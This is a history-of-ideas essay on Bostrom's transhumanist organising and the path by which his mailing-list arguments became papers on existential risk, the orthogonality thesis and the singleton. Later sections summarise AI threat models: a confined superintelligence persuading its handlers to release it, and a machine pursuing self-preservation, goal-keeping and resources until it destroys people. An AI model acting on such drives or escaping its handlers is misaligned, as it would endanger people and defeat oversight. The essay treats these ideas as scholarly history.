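The example suggests why the politics mattered to him. The imaginary supporter of a dictator may want everything other transhumanists want, and disagrees with them only about how to avoid a catastrophe. If new technology could kill everyone, people need to be able to ask how much central control it would take to prevent that, which is harder in a movement that has already rejected central control. Bostrom did not spell this out, so it is only a guess at his reasons.

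Bostrom had misdescribed the principles but described the people who held them fairly well. James Hughes, a public policy lecturer in Connecticut who later became the WTA's executive director, collected the evidence in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). The first issue of *Extropy* had listed libertarian politics among its topics, and a 1991 issue had carried an essay on privately produced law. In 2000, More replaced "spontaneous order" with the milder "open society". Even so, 56 per cent of respondents to a survey of the Extropians list in early 2002 called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Hughes was arguing for a social-democratic transhumanism, but the survey result does not depend on his politics.

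Bostrom was less inclusive than More about religion. More expected Christian, Islamic and Mormon versions of transhumanism to appear as the ideas spread. Bostrom wanted to define transhumanism in a way that excluded them, and compared "Islamic Transhumanism" to "Christian Science". More made the better forecast, since there is now a Mormon Transhumanist Association.

### What Pearce brought

In 1995 Pearce, a British utilitarian, had written *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He did not think of himself as a transhumanist until Mitchell Porter, later one of the commentators in Hanson's singularity debate, told him in 1996 that the manifesto counted as transhumanism. Pearce was not wholly convinced. He recalled in an interview with Timeship Buddha that he associated the word with the American West Coast and "libertarian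 free-market fundamentalism".

Bostrom wrote to Pearce in 1997 with questions about the manifesto, and they later met. Pearce told Vallinder (2011) that the idea of an umbrella organisation for transhumanists was Bostrom's. Pearce doubted that ending suffering was central to their agenda, but Bostrom persuaded him. Pearce also nagged Bostrom into getting a website, and Bostrom's emails from the period list a home page on Pearce's domain. Pearce was recalling these events many years later, but his account fits the October 1997 message.

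Pearce therefore came to the WTA with his own ethical cause and a dislike of Extropian politics. He also shared the work. When Bostrom opened a list for active volunteers on 27 February 1998, he said he had added everyone who had contacted "me or Dave" (Bostrom 1998, *WTA mailing list*).

### The announcement of February 1998

Three months after the planned meeting, the British association had become the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). On 2 February 1998, Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) gave the Extropians an unofficial first notice of it, with a mission statement that gave its purpose as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The WTA would promote research into the science and philosophy of the future, encourage reasoned debate, and help researchers exchange ideas. It would also make the public more aware of the benefits, "but also the risks", of the technologies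 people would use to overcome their biological limits. It planned to do this through a journal, conferences, informed media coverage and a website.

Very little of this existed yet. Membership was free, the website was unfinished, and Bostrom was looking for someone to design a logo. He signed the message from the philosophy department at the LSE, where, according to his CV, he was a teaching assistant in logic that year. He had therefore declared legitimation as an aim two years before he received his doctorate and took up his first lectureship.

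However, Bostrom wanted to make transhumanism as a whole respectable, and the announcement does not mention AI. AI was also not prominent among the risks he was then describing to newcomers. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) listed the extinction of intelligent life among the prospects ahead and judged the risks of new technology to be as enormous as the benefits. But the dangers he named were nuclear, chemical and biological disasters, and nanotechnology in the hands of terrorists. He discussed superintelligent machines in a separate entry without any warning, at least in the lightly revised 2001 text that survives on his website. In a postscript dated September 2001, he wrote that the main task had once been to make people aware of these technologies, but that he now paid more attention to obstacles and downsides.

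Seven years after the announcement, Bostrom (2005) wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the WTA was founded because transhumanists needed a general organisation that covered the whole political spectrum. He added that he and Pearce also wanted a more mature and "academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. As a founder writing from Oxford, he had an obvious interest in remembering it this way, but his messages from 1997 and 1998 support his account of both the political and academic aims. The charge of cultishness was also older than the WTA, since *The Observer* had called the Extropians a cult in 1995. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, likewise described the WTA as "less libertarian and more academically spirited" than the Extropians.

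The mission dates from early 1998, but Bostrom's CV and Hughes both give 1997 as the founding year. That date may refer to the first plans with Pearce.

### The Declaration and the FAQ

The WTA's two founding documents were the *Transhumanist Declaration*, a short statement of principles, and the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a much longer explanation of them. Bostrom produced the FAQ, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. Pearce, More, Anders Sandberg and Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist, supplied major parts or ideas. More's involvement shows that the break with the Extropians was far from complete.

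The Declaration has seven points, which Hughes reprints in full. The second calls for systematic research into coming technologies and their long-term consequences. The fifth says it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through "ill-motivated technophobia", and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The sixth calls for forums for rational debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". The seventh extends moral concern to all sentience, including artificial minds and animals, and declines to support any party or platform. Hughes presumes this concern for all sentience came from Pearce, who mentions it when he talks about the WTA's founding.

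More's 1996 principles contained no warning about extinction like the fifth point's. Bostrom and others discussed disasters at length on the Extropians list, so Hughes goes too far in presenting this as a complete break and saying that the Extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe or trusted the market to deal with it. The Declaration made the worry about extinction part of the movement's official creed, alongside a demand for institutions that could act on it.

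The FAQ was also more accepting of government than most Extropians were. It answered the worry that only the rich would benefit from enhancement by arguing that new technologies eventually reach the poor too, but it accepted that some, such as ways of raising intelligence, might widen inequality. It suggested that a society that found this unacceptable could redistribute more wealth through taxes and free services, perhaps even paying for genetic enhancement through social security. It also expressed the hope that stable democratic traditions and the international rule of law would help protect ordinary humans from posthumans. This made redistribution and regulation normal subjects for discussion without committing the WTA to the left.

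According to Hughes, the Extropians gave the WTA a tense reception at first. But by March 2002 the Extropy Institute and about a dozen other groups had formally affiliated with it, and some 1,500 people had signed up as basic members. The WTA had begun to organise more formally in November 2001, electing a board with Bostrom as chair and incorporating in Connecticut. Because it wanted to be academically respectable, it had little choice but to vote in February 2002 to reject all doctrines of racial supremacy as incompatible with transhumanism, after Hughes had exposed a neo-Nazi site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites.

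### The journal and its referees

Bostrom and Pearce founded the *Journal of Transhumanism* in early 1998, and the WTA published it until 2004. It was meant for serious work that existing journals would reject as too speculative, radical or interdisciplinary. Bostrom was its first editor-in-chief, but he gave up the job within the year.

Robin Hanson succeeded him and promptly asked the Extropians to volunteer as referees. He told them that the journal had published two articles and that he hoped it would earn "a reputation as an academic quality journal". It already used peer review but didn't have enough qualified referees for its wide range of subjects. Hanson asked volunteers to send a paragraph on their areas of expertise, with evidence such as degrees, publications or projects. He mentioned that the slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks.

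Some of the early referees may therefore have been Extropians who had volunteered. This doesn't make the reviewing a sham, since Hanson asked for credentials and a new journal in an unusual field has to recruit referees where it can. But the editor of the *Journal of Transhumanism* came from the movement and sought referees partly within it, so publication there is weaker evidence that academic philosophers at large accepted a paper. The same caution applies to Bostrom's paper on existential risks, which the journal published in 2002. Oxford's online archive lists his 2005 history, also published in the journal, simply as "peer reviewed".

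Later editors wanted a conventional scholarly journal. Russell Blackford's 2008 editorial, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*, lists the four previous editors as Bostrom, Hanson, Mark Walker and Hughes. Walker has since returned to the post. The journal has accepted roughly 20 per cent of submissions over its life, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. In a 2015 message to readers, Blackford wrote that he expected most authors to work in universities and held all of them to standards similar to those of established journals. He also admitted to "rather stretched resources" and a large backlog, and closed the journal to new submissions for the rest of the year.

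The journal has changed its name twice, first to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and then to the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. Its official history dates the first change to November 2004, but this must be wrong, because Hughes was already using the new name in March 2002. Both changes moved the name further from the word "transhumanism", presumably because the word put off some of the academics the editors hoped to attract.

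### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a non-profit think tank, which took over the journal that November. Bostrom said IEET's purpose was to promote "the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities". Not all of the fellows it appointed called themselves transhumanists, and in 2006 it held a conference on human enhancement and human rights at Stanford Law School. The WTA remained a membership organisation with a more activist approach. The division made sense because a scholar might be willing to write for an ethics institute without wanting to join a movement.

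Bostrom co-founded the WTA as a broader alternative to the Extropians, but it did not escape the political quarrels it had set out to avoid. Libertarians and left-liberals fought over its direction in 2004, and it ended up leaning centre-left. According to a leadership-change notice from Humanity+, as the WTA is now called, the Extropy Institute closed in 2004 and its former president, Natasha Vita-More, went on to chair Humanity+ and then serve as its executive director until August 2024.

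It is unclear when Bostrom gave up his roles in the two organisations. His CV dates his editorship of the journal to 1997–1998 but gives no end date for his work with the WTA, and its list of positions leaves out IEET. In December 2007, *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007) introduced both men as the WTA's co-founders, but this does not show whether Bostrom was still active in it.

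His reasons are no better documented. The most likely explanation is that he no longer needed either body. From 2005 he could work on the same questions full-time at FHI, whose early research, Ough reports, was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. He may also have wanted some distance from the transhumanist label, but there is no good evidence for that, and he kept publishing openly transhumanist essays for several years.

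### Did transhumanism become an academic discipline?

Taken literally, the 1998 aim of making transhumanism a mainstream discipline failed. Mainstream disciplines have departments, degrees and jobs, but a student cannot ordinarily take a degree in transhumanism or apply for a lectureship in it. The movement's own journal survived, but it had too few people to handle its submissions.

Many of its topics did become academic, mostly under other names. In the 2005 history, Bostrom wrote that over the previous couple of decades academia had "picked up the ball" and begun analysing transhumanist questions, especially in bioethics. Two of his main examples, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and Jonathan Glover's *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, date from 1984, fourteen years before the WTA existed. Parfit and Glover were established philosophers writing about future generations and genetic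 engineering, so the association did not start academic interest in these subjects. Bostrom later contributed to the same literature. His CV includes a 2003 article on genetic enhancement from "a transhumanist perspective" in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, and a 2009 Oxford University Press volume titled *Human Enhancement*.

Scholars have also begun to study transhumanists. Elise Bohan's *A history of transhumanism* (2018), a doctoral thesis from a department of modern history, is by her account the first book-length history of the movement. The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, treat transhumanism as a strand of international political thought. Penn State University Press launched the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* in 2017, and IEET's *Call for Manuscripts* (2019) lists Blackford on its editorial board. Transhumanism has therefore received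 academic attention, but historians of a movement need not share its aims.

Transhumanism also might never have been able to become a discipline. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* contains an objection to More's description of it as, among other things, "an area of study". The argument is that transhumanists have faith that enhancement will do more good than harm, so a researcher who concluded that the dangers outweighed the benefits would contradict the ideology. Bostrom had a partial answer in his 1998 essay, where he wrote that transhumanists should hold no principle beyond doubt, including transhumanism itself. Blackford likewise invited sceptical and unsympathetic articles. But a transhumanist who became convinced that enhancement was a mistake would presumably stop being a transhumanist, while a bioethicist could reach the same conclusion and remain a bioethicist. That is a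 good reason for the work to have settled in bioethics and other existing fields, where researchers could study the movement's questions without first accepting its hopes.

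## How did ideas from the lists become academic papers?

Bostrom was writing academic-style papers about machine intelligence in the same years that he was posting about it, and one of them repeats an argument he sent to the Extropians in January 1997. Over the next fifteen years, three ideas from his informal discussions reached print in a more careful form: existential risk, the claim that great intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and the singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Existential risk went from a talk to a journal in less than a year. The singleton took more than three years to appear in a journal and more than seven to become the main subject of a paper.

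### Papers from the same years as the posts

Bostrom dated *Predictions from Philosophy?* April 1997 and revised it that October and again in September 1998. He wanted some philosophers to become polymaths who would work out what new technology was likely to do. He argued that new disciplines had often developed within philosophy until they could become independent, and that philosophy's training in analysis would help anyone trying to combine findings from many sciences. He also thought some old philosophical problems, such as personal identity, had practical consequences. If most people come to believe that a person does not survive uploading, few of them will upload.

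His first extended example was the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose there are two urns in front of you, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you do not know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1/10 if the urn is the small one and 1/1,000,000 if it is the large one. If you started with even odds, Bayes' theorem gives this probability that you drew from the small urn:

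(1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

Carter and Leslie replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. You are roughly number 60 billion. That is much more likely if only 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will, so they conclude that you should think early extinction more likely than you did before. Bostrom had once believed he could explain what was wrong with this argument, but he was no longer sure.

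He also proposed a new field, the "philosophy of superintelligence". He put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50 per cent. The questions he listed for the field included whether a superintelligence's makers could program it to be good, whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation, and whether one superintelligence could control another. He saw no reason to treat such questions as less academically legitimate than those of aesthetics or political philosophy.

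To show how a philosopher might begin, Bostrom repeated his argument from the list about a machine that can rewire itself and would rather switch on its own pleasure than solve a physics problem. He described a dislike of tampering with one's own motives as an *internal* value, a correction he had accepted from Hanson in February 1997. He did not credit Hanson there, but thanked him among 23 people, including the philosophers Nancy Cartwright, Colin Howson and Derek Parfit, as well as Finney, Sandberg and Pearce.

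Bostrom may have drafted the paper before he posted its argument to the list. He mentions that NASA announced possible traces of Martian life "a few months" before he wrote the first version, and that announcement came in August 1996. He could therefore have had a draft when he posted in January, and then improved it after Hanson's reply. Only the revised text survives, so there is no way to be sure.

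*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), published in a futures studies journal, was a narrower forecast. Bostrom argued that computers would match the brain's processing capacity within a few decades, and that neuroscience might by then have revealed enough about how the brain works for programmers to copy it. In 1999 he wrote a similar article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which the journal *Futures* published in 2003 with responses from five commentators.

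In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom replied to his critics. He restated his claims that there was a substantial probability that machines would outsmart people within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the subject therefore deserved serious attention. Jerry Ravetz objected that anyone familiar with malfunctioning computer systems would give up such fantasies. Bostrom answered that brains work reliably with unreliable parts, and that a machine modelled on the brain could tolerate faults too. Steve Fuller asked for a reason to think that ordinary middle-class people would have access to these machines. Bostrom replied that software costs very little to copy, and that even a few such machines could make inventions that affected everyone.

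Another commentator, Rakesh Kapoor, thought AI had no link with human moral values and pointed out that Bostrom belonged to the transhumanist movement. Bostrom replied that he was involved in transhumanism, and had written the article, because he was deeply concerned about where technology was heading. His academic readers therefore knew about his membership, and at least one of them saw it as a reason for suspicion. But these readers challenged his forecast much more than his views on machine motives. Yudkowsky and Billy Brown had already challenged his views on motives more forcefully on the Extropians list.

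### Existential risk

In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a gathering in Palo Alto of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He expanded it into a paper and on 12 May announced the draft to the Extropians from his Yale address, with a "spoiler-warning" for anyone who planned to hear him present it at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he also offered the draft to Foresight's readers, asked for comments and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. His first audiences were therefore nanotechnology enthusiasts, Extropians and other transhumanists.

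Bostrom made some changes before the paper appeared in March 2002. The abstract he sent to the Extropians concentrated on nanotechnology and machine intelligence, but the published version also mentioned nuclear holocaust. In May 2001 he had written of threats that could ruin the potential of "human civilization". By 2002 he had changed this phrase to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which more clearly includes posthumans and machines.

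Bostrom defined the new category by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. He gave the following examples of the six resulting types.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Car theft | Death |
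| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A third measure, probability, applies to every box. Bostrom meant the best current estimate of probability, so a danger can be real at the time even if it later proves physically impossible. He therefore counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, since some people then feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

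An existential disaster does not have to kill anyone. It is enough that it permanently and drastically reduces what intelligent life could have become. Bostrom named four kinds:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that cause extinction.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently prevent them from becoming posthuman.
- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world that is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
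- **Whimpers** begin with a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses almost everything we value.

Three of these four definitions refer to posthumans. If technology stalled and people went on living much as they do now for a very long time, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster, a crunch he called "technological arrest". A reader who sees no great loss in humanity staying as it is could accept most of his worries about extinction but would have to reject this part of the classification. Transhumanism therefore affected the concept's content as well as its first audience.

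Bostrom treated AI as one danger among many. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, though he said the order was mainly meant to start a discussion. In his example, programmers mistakenly make a subgoal into the machine's ultimate goal. When people tell it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He also listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, along with a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world. He considered a conventional war between people and robots of about human intelligence extremely unlikely.

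Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks, and he gave several reasons for treating these risks separately. People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to learn from it. Markets are likely to supply too little protection because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they pay. The harm may also be many times greater because of the number of future people who would lose their lives or prospects.

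Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so extinction is the worst case whatever we do. Following maximin would therefore mean choosing the action that is best if extinction is imminent, which Bostrom said implies that we should all start partying.

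Bostrom also wanted people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which gave him a better answer to the question of timing he had argued over with Yudkowsky. A superintelligence could help to build defences against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so it was better for superintelligence to come first. But a badly programmed superintelligence would be no help, so the conclusion depends on how likely its makers are to get its goals right, and Bostrom did not estimate that.

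His overall estimate was bolder, as he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he gave no calculation or time limit. Bostrom (2009) later cited the figure in *The Future of Humanity* as an estimate for "this century". He also described the 2002 paper as introducing the concept of existential risk, and admitted that publication bias might explain such alarming numbers, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

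Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in the WTA's own journal. He thanked several anonymous referees, as well as Hanson and Leslie, and said he had benefited from discussions with the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose. Some later copies give his address as Oxford, but he had presented, circulated and published the paper before he had any post there. The university's repository entry, dating from 2008, names the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies as publisher, but Bostrom and Hughes founded that institute in 2004, after the paper came out.

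### Intelligence without good motives

In the message that Yudkowsky quoted in December 1998, Bostrom had written, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." His evidence was that some clever people are wicked.

Almost five years later, Bostrom made a broader claim in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which gave his address as Oxford's philosophy faculty. He wrote that artificial minds "need not share our human motivational tendencies". A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, or it might have a completely arbitrary goal. His example of an arbitrary goal was park benches in 1998 and paperclips in 2003. In 1998 he had found "nothing implausible" about the park-bench machine, and in 2003 he used the same words about the superintelligence that wanted only to serve.

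The 2003 paper also contains a short version of an argument Bostrom had made to Brown and Yudkowsky, that a machine would keep its fundamental values. It would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. Bostrom compared such a machine to a friend who truly cares about you and therefore wants to go on caring.

In 1999 Yudkowsky had objected that people change their fundamental values all the time. Bostrom now accepted that the argument might not apply to people, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. He concluded that programmers should give a superintelligence an explicit top goal so that the argument would apply to it. This improved on the debate with Yudkowsky because it turned an assumption about how minds work into a recommendation about how to build them. But the recommendation also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a machine given the wrong top goal would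 protect it as strongly as the right one.

Bostrom still hoped that a superintelligence could work out what people meant. He suggested that if we are unsure how to judge an outcome, we could ask it to estimate what we would have concluded after thinking for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. But he gave much more attention than before to what might go wrong. The makers might build the machine to serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might make a big mistake in the machine's goals, or bring about a "false utopia" that looked desirable at first but had irreversibly lost something essential. Even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it, a claim for which he cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from a web page by Yudkowsky.

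The paper's references still reflect the conversation Bostrom had been having on the mailing list. The ten items are two of his own papers, two web publications by Yudkowsky, Hanson's singularity debate, and works by Drexler, Vinge, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Robert Freitas. None is a work of academic moral philosophy, although Bostrom discusses moral knowledge and motivation and wrote from one of the world's largest philosophy faculties.

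That had changed by 2012, when Bostrom published *The Superintelligent Will* from FHI in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of AI. He now called the claim the orthogonality thesis and stated it in general terms: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He allowed some minor exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

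The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He had already described intelligent behaviour as "smart, purposeful action" in a February 1999 post, *Re: Posthuman mind control*. The definition let him avoid an old philosophical dispute about whether preferences can be irrational. Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that his preferences are irrational. Bostrom did not need to decide whether Parfit was right, because the man might still plan brilliantly for the life he wants, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

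Bostrom then considered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would acquire moral beliefs and that these beliefs would move it to act well. Hume's theory of motivation would answer this, because Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom offered three ways to do without it:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate it to do.
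- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- It might have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Bostrom went further and supposed, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them must act on them. Even then, he argued, a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand those facts fully. His 2012 argument therefore did not depend on a superintelligence knowing what was good, which he had been inclined to assume in 1998.

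In 1998 Bostrom had cited wicked human geniuses as evidence, but in 2012 he warned against drawing any conclusions about machines from people. Human minds, he wrote, form a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. The later argument is stronger because it does not rely on human examples. A sceptic could have answered the earlier one by saying that human wickedness comes from evolution and that a machine would be free of it.

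The drawback is that the thesis establishes less than it may seem to. It concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom explains in a footnote that this does not mean anyone could easily build a superintelligence with a chosen goal. Philosophers who think that real intelligence includes moral insight can also object that he excludes their view by definition. His reasonable reply was that a machine with enough planning ability would be dangerous whatever we called that ability.

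To explain why such a machine would be dangerous, Bostrom needed a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which developed work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones: to survive, keep their goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. A machine that only wants to calculate more digits of pi can use more computers for the job, and more matter to build them. It might cooperate with people while that helped, and destroy them once it expected to get more digits that way. Bostrom had made the point about resources to Brown in March 1999, in one sentence about our atoms. In 2012 he reached it as the conclusion of a systematic argument, and observed in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources".

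He also qualified his old claim that agents do not choose to change their fundamental values. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust its promises, or because storing a complicated goal took more resources than it was worth. People who decide to have a child may expect to value the child in a way they do not yet. In the 1999 exchange, Bostrom had said that people almost never changed such values by rational choice, so Yudkowsky's objection had more merit than Bostrom allowed at the time. Three anonymous referees and several colleagues, including Sandberg, commented on the paper.

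### The singleton

Bostrom's earliest surviving definition of a singleton comes from the open discussion of Vinge's ideas in 1998. On 8 September, in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, he described it as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and by standards it sets for itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future". Yudkowsky seemed to think that a singleton ruled out all competition, and Bostrom corrected him, pointing out that it could allow as much competition as it liked inside its borders. He linked to a paper on the subject that he called "bulky but very unfinished".

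He was still unhappy with the definition on 22 November. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he explained that a singleton did not need to be a single mind and might contain many independent minds, including human ones. He thought it mattered more that a singleton avoided waste on a global scale. Hanson had described a future in which rival colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to expand, and a singleton would prevent this. Bostrom thought he might finish the paper over Christmas, but he seems not to have done so.

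The idea first reached a journal in an appendix to the 2002 paper on existential risks, where Bostrom used it to explain one kind of whimper. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would be fast. The things we value, such as play, might not be the most productive uses of their resources. Minds that put resources into such "hobbies" would then lose ground to minds that did not, and might die out. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a rival society without such a tax would overtake it. The only solution might be a single agent at the highest level of organisation. Bostrom called this eleven-step argument a "suggestive narrative" and did not claim it was a proof.

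Bostrom later devoted a paper of only a few pages to the subject. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, but a world government with independent space colonies within reach would not.

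Bostrom added two less obvious cases, one in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values, and another in which everyone adopts a self-enforcing moral code that rewards those who follow it. He counted both as an "agency" in a broad sense. This stretches the word a long way, because nobody in such a world has to decide anything on behalf of the whole. He wanted a term that broad because he was interested in the ability of all these arrangements to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

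The short paper is also more balanced than the posts. Bostrom argued that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because no other country could invade it, overtake it, take in its refugees or set it a better example. His prediction was also more cautious, as he now said only that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton *eventually*. As evidence he cited the long growth of human societies from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions, but it takes some optimism to extend that trend to its limit. He acknowledged that although better surveillance would help a central power, cryptography might weaken one.

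In a footnote, Bostrom described the paper as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. This is accurate about publication, but it omits the mailing list, where he had defined the term and begun revising it four years earlier. Anyone who relied on the footnote would date the idea to his time at Yale, but he already had it as a doctoral student.

### The journals compared

While these papers were appearing in scattered journals, Bostrom was also publishing in some of the best-known journals in philosophy. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* in *Mind* in 1999 and *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2002. Both are part of his work on anthropic reasoning, the study of how to account for the fact that we can only observe a world in which observers exist. His doctoral dissertation was on the same subject, and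 the philosopher Robert Nozick chose it for a Routledge series. The table shows these two articles beside the papers on AI and the future.

| Paper | Publication | Main readership |
|---|---|---|
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | *International Journal of Futures Studies*, 1998 | Futurists |
| *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* | *Mind*, 1999 | Academic philosophers |
| *Predictions from Philosophy?* | *Coloquia Manilana*, 1999 | A small academic readership |
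| *Existential Risks* | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2002 | Transhumanists and sympathetic academics |
| *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2002 | Academic philosophers |
| *When Machines Outsmart Humans* | *Futures*, 2003 | Futurists |
| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, 2006 | A small academic readership |
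| *What is a Singleton?* | *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*, 2006 | A small academic readership |
| *The Superintelligent Will* | *Minds and Machines*, 2012 | Philosophers of AI and cognitive science |

The 2003 ethics paper probably began as a talk at a conference on systems research and cybernetics, since Bostrom's CV lists *The Ethics of Superintelligent Machines* in the proceedings of one that year. The journal that printed his paper on singletons published his work unusually often. By his own list, it published or reprinted nine of his pieces between 2005 and 2007, including the *Transhumanist FAQ*, so publication there is weak evidence that philosophers in general had accepted the idea of a singleton.

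Mainstream journals did publish work on human extinction, since that is the subject of the Doomsday argument. But philosophers had already been debating that argument for several years, and Bostrom could contribute without asking anyone to believe in nanotechnology or thinking machines. There was no comparable literature on machine motives for him to join. The two lines of work met in the 2002 paper on existential risks, where he used anthropic reasoning to warn that our survival so far may be weak evidence about our chances. Even if most planets with life suffered a disaster before observers evolved, we would still find ourselves on one of the planets that escaped. He also cited his own article in *Mind* when he argued that the Doomsday argument, even if sound in theory, did not apply to our actual situation.

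Some of Bostrom's futurist work did appear in established philosophy journals. In 2003 the *Philosophical Quarterly* published his simulation argument, and *Utilitas*, a journal of moral philosophy, published *Astronomical Waste*, on the value lost when technological progress is delayed. Both papers use futuristic premises to address questions that philosophers already recognised, the first about knowledge and the second about value. It is unclear whether Bostrom submitted his AI papers to the leading journals, since a CV does not list rejections. He may have sent them where he expected interested readers. The claim about machine motives that he had made to Yudkowsky in 1998 took more than thirteen years to appear in an established philosophy journal under the name orthogonality.

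## What did the Oxford post add?

By the time Bostrom reached Oxford in 2003, he had published his definition of existential risk and developed many of his later views on machine motives in debates with the Extropians. The two-year fellowship gave him a salary and the prestige of an Oxford affiliation. It also brought him into contact with a donor whose money let him hire colleagues. Nine years after the Future of Humanity Institute opened, he published *Superintelligence*, which made him well known outside philosophy.

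### James Martin's money

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough describes as the largest gift in the university's history at the time. The money set up the James Martin 21st Century School, a group of research institutes spanning the university's faculties. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts Martin's first grant to FHI and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift. The initial grant paid for Bostrom and three researchers for three years.

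Nobody can now say exactly how Bostrom got the money. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff told a more dramatic story, in which Oxford sat the two men together at a dinner and Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism until Martin was "blown away". But Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. He no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013. The two men had come across each other before the gift, so the dinner may have mattered less than it does in the staff's story.

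In both versions, Bostrom had to persuade Martin, a wealthy futurist who already thought of this as a "make or break century". There is no sign that Oxford's philosophers decided on their own that existential risk deserved an institute. Sandberg finds it surprising that FHI started at all, because academic funders prefer subjects that have prestige and a track record and clearly belong to some discipline, and FHI's subjects met none of these criteria. Bostrom's post helped because it put him at the university where Martin was about to spend his money.

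### The Extropians at FHI

Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires. He interviewed in Oxford in July 2005, where he explained some neuroscience to members of the philosophy faculty and mentioned that he could also design websites. He started work in January 2006. For a while he and Bostrom lodged in Derek Parfit's house.

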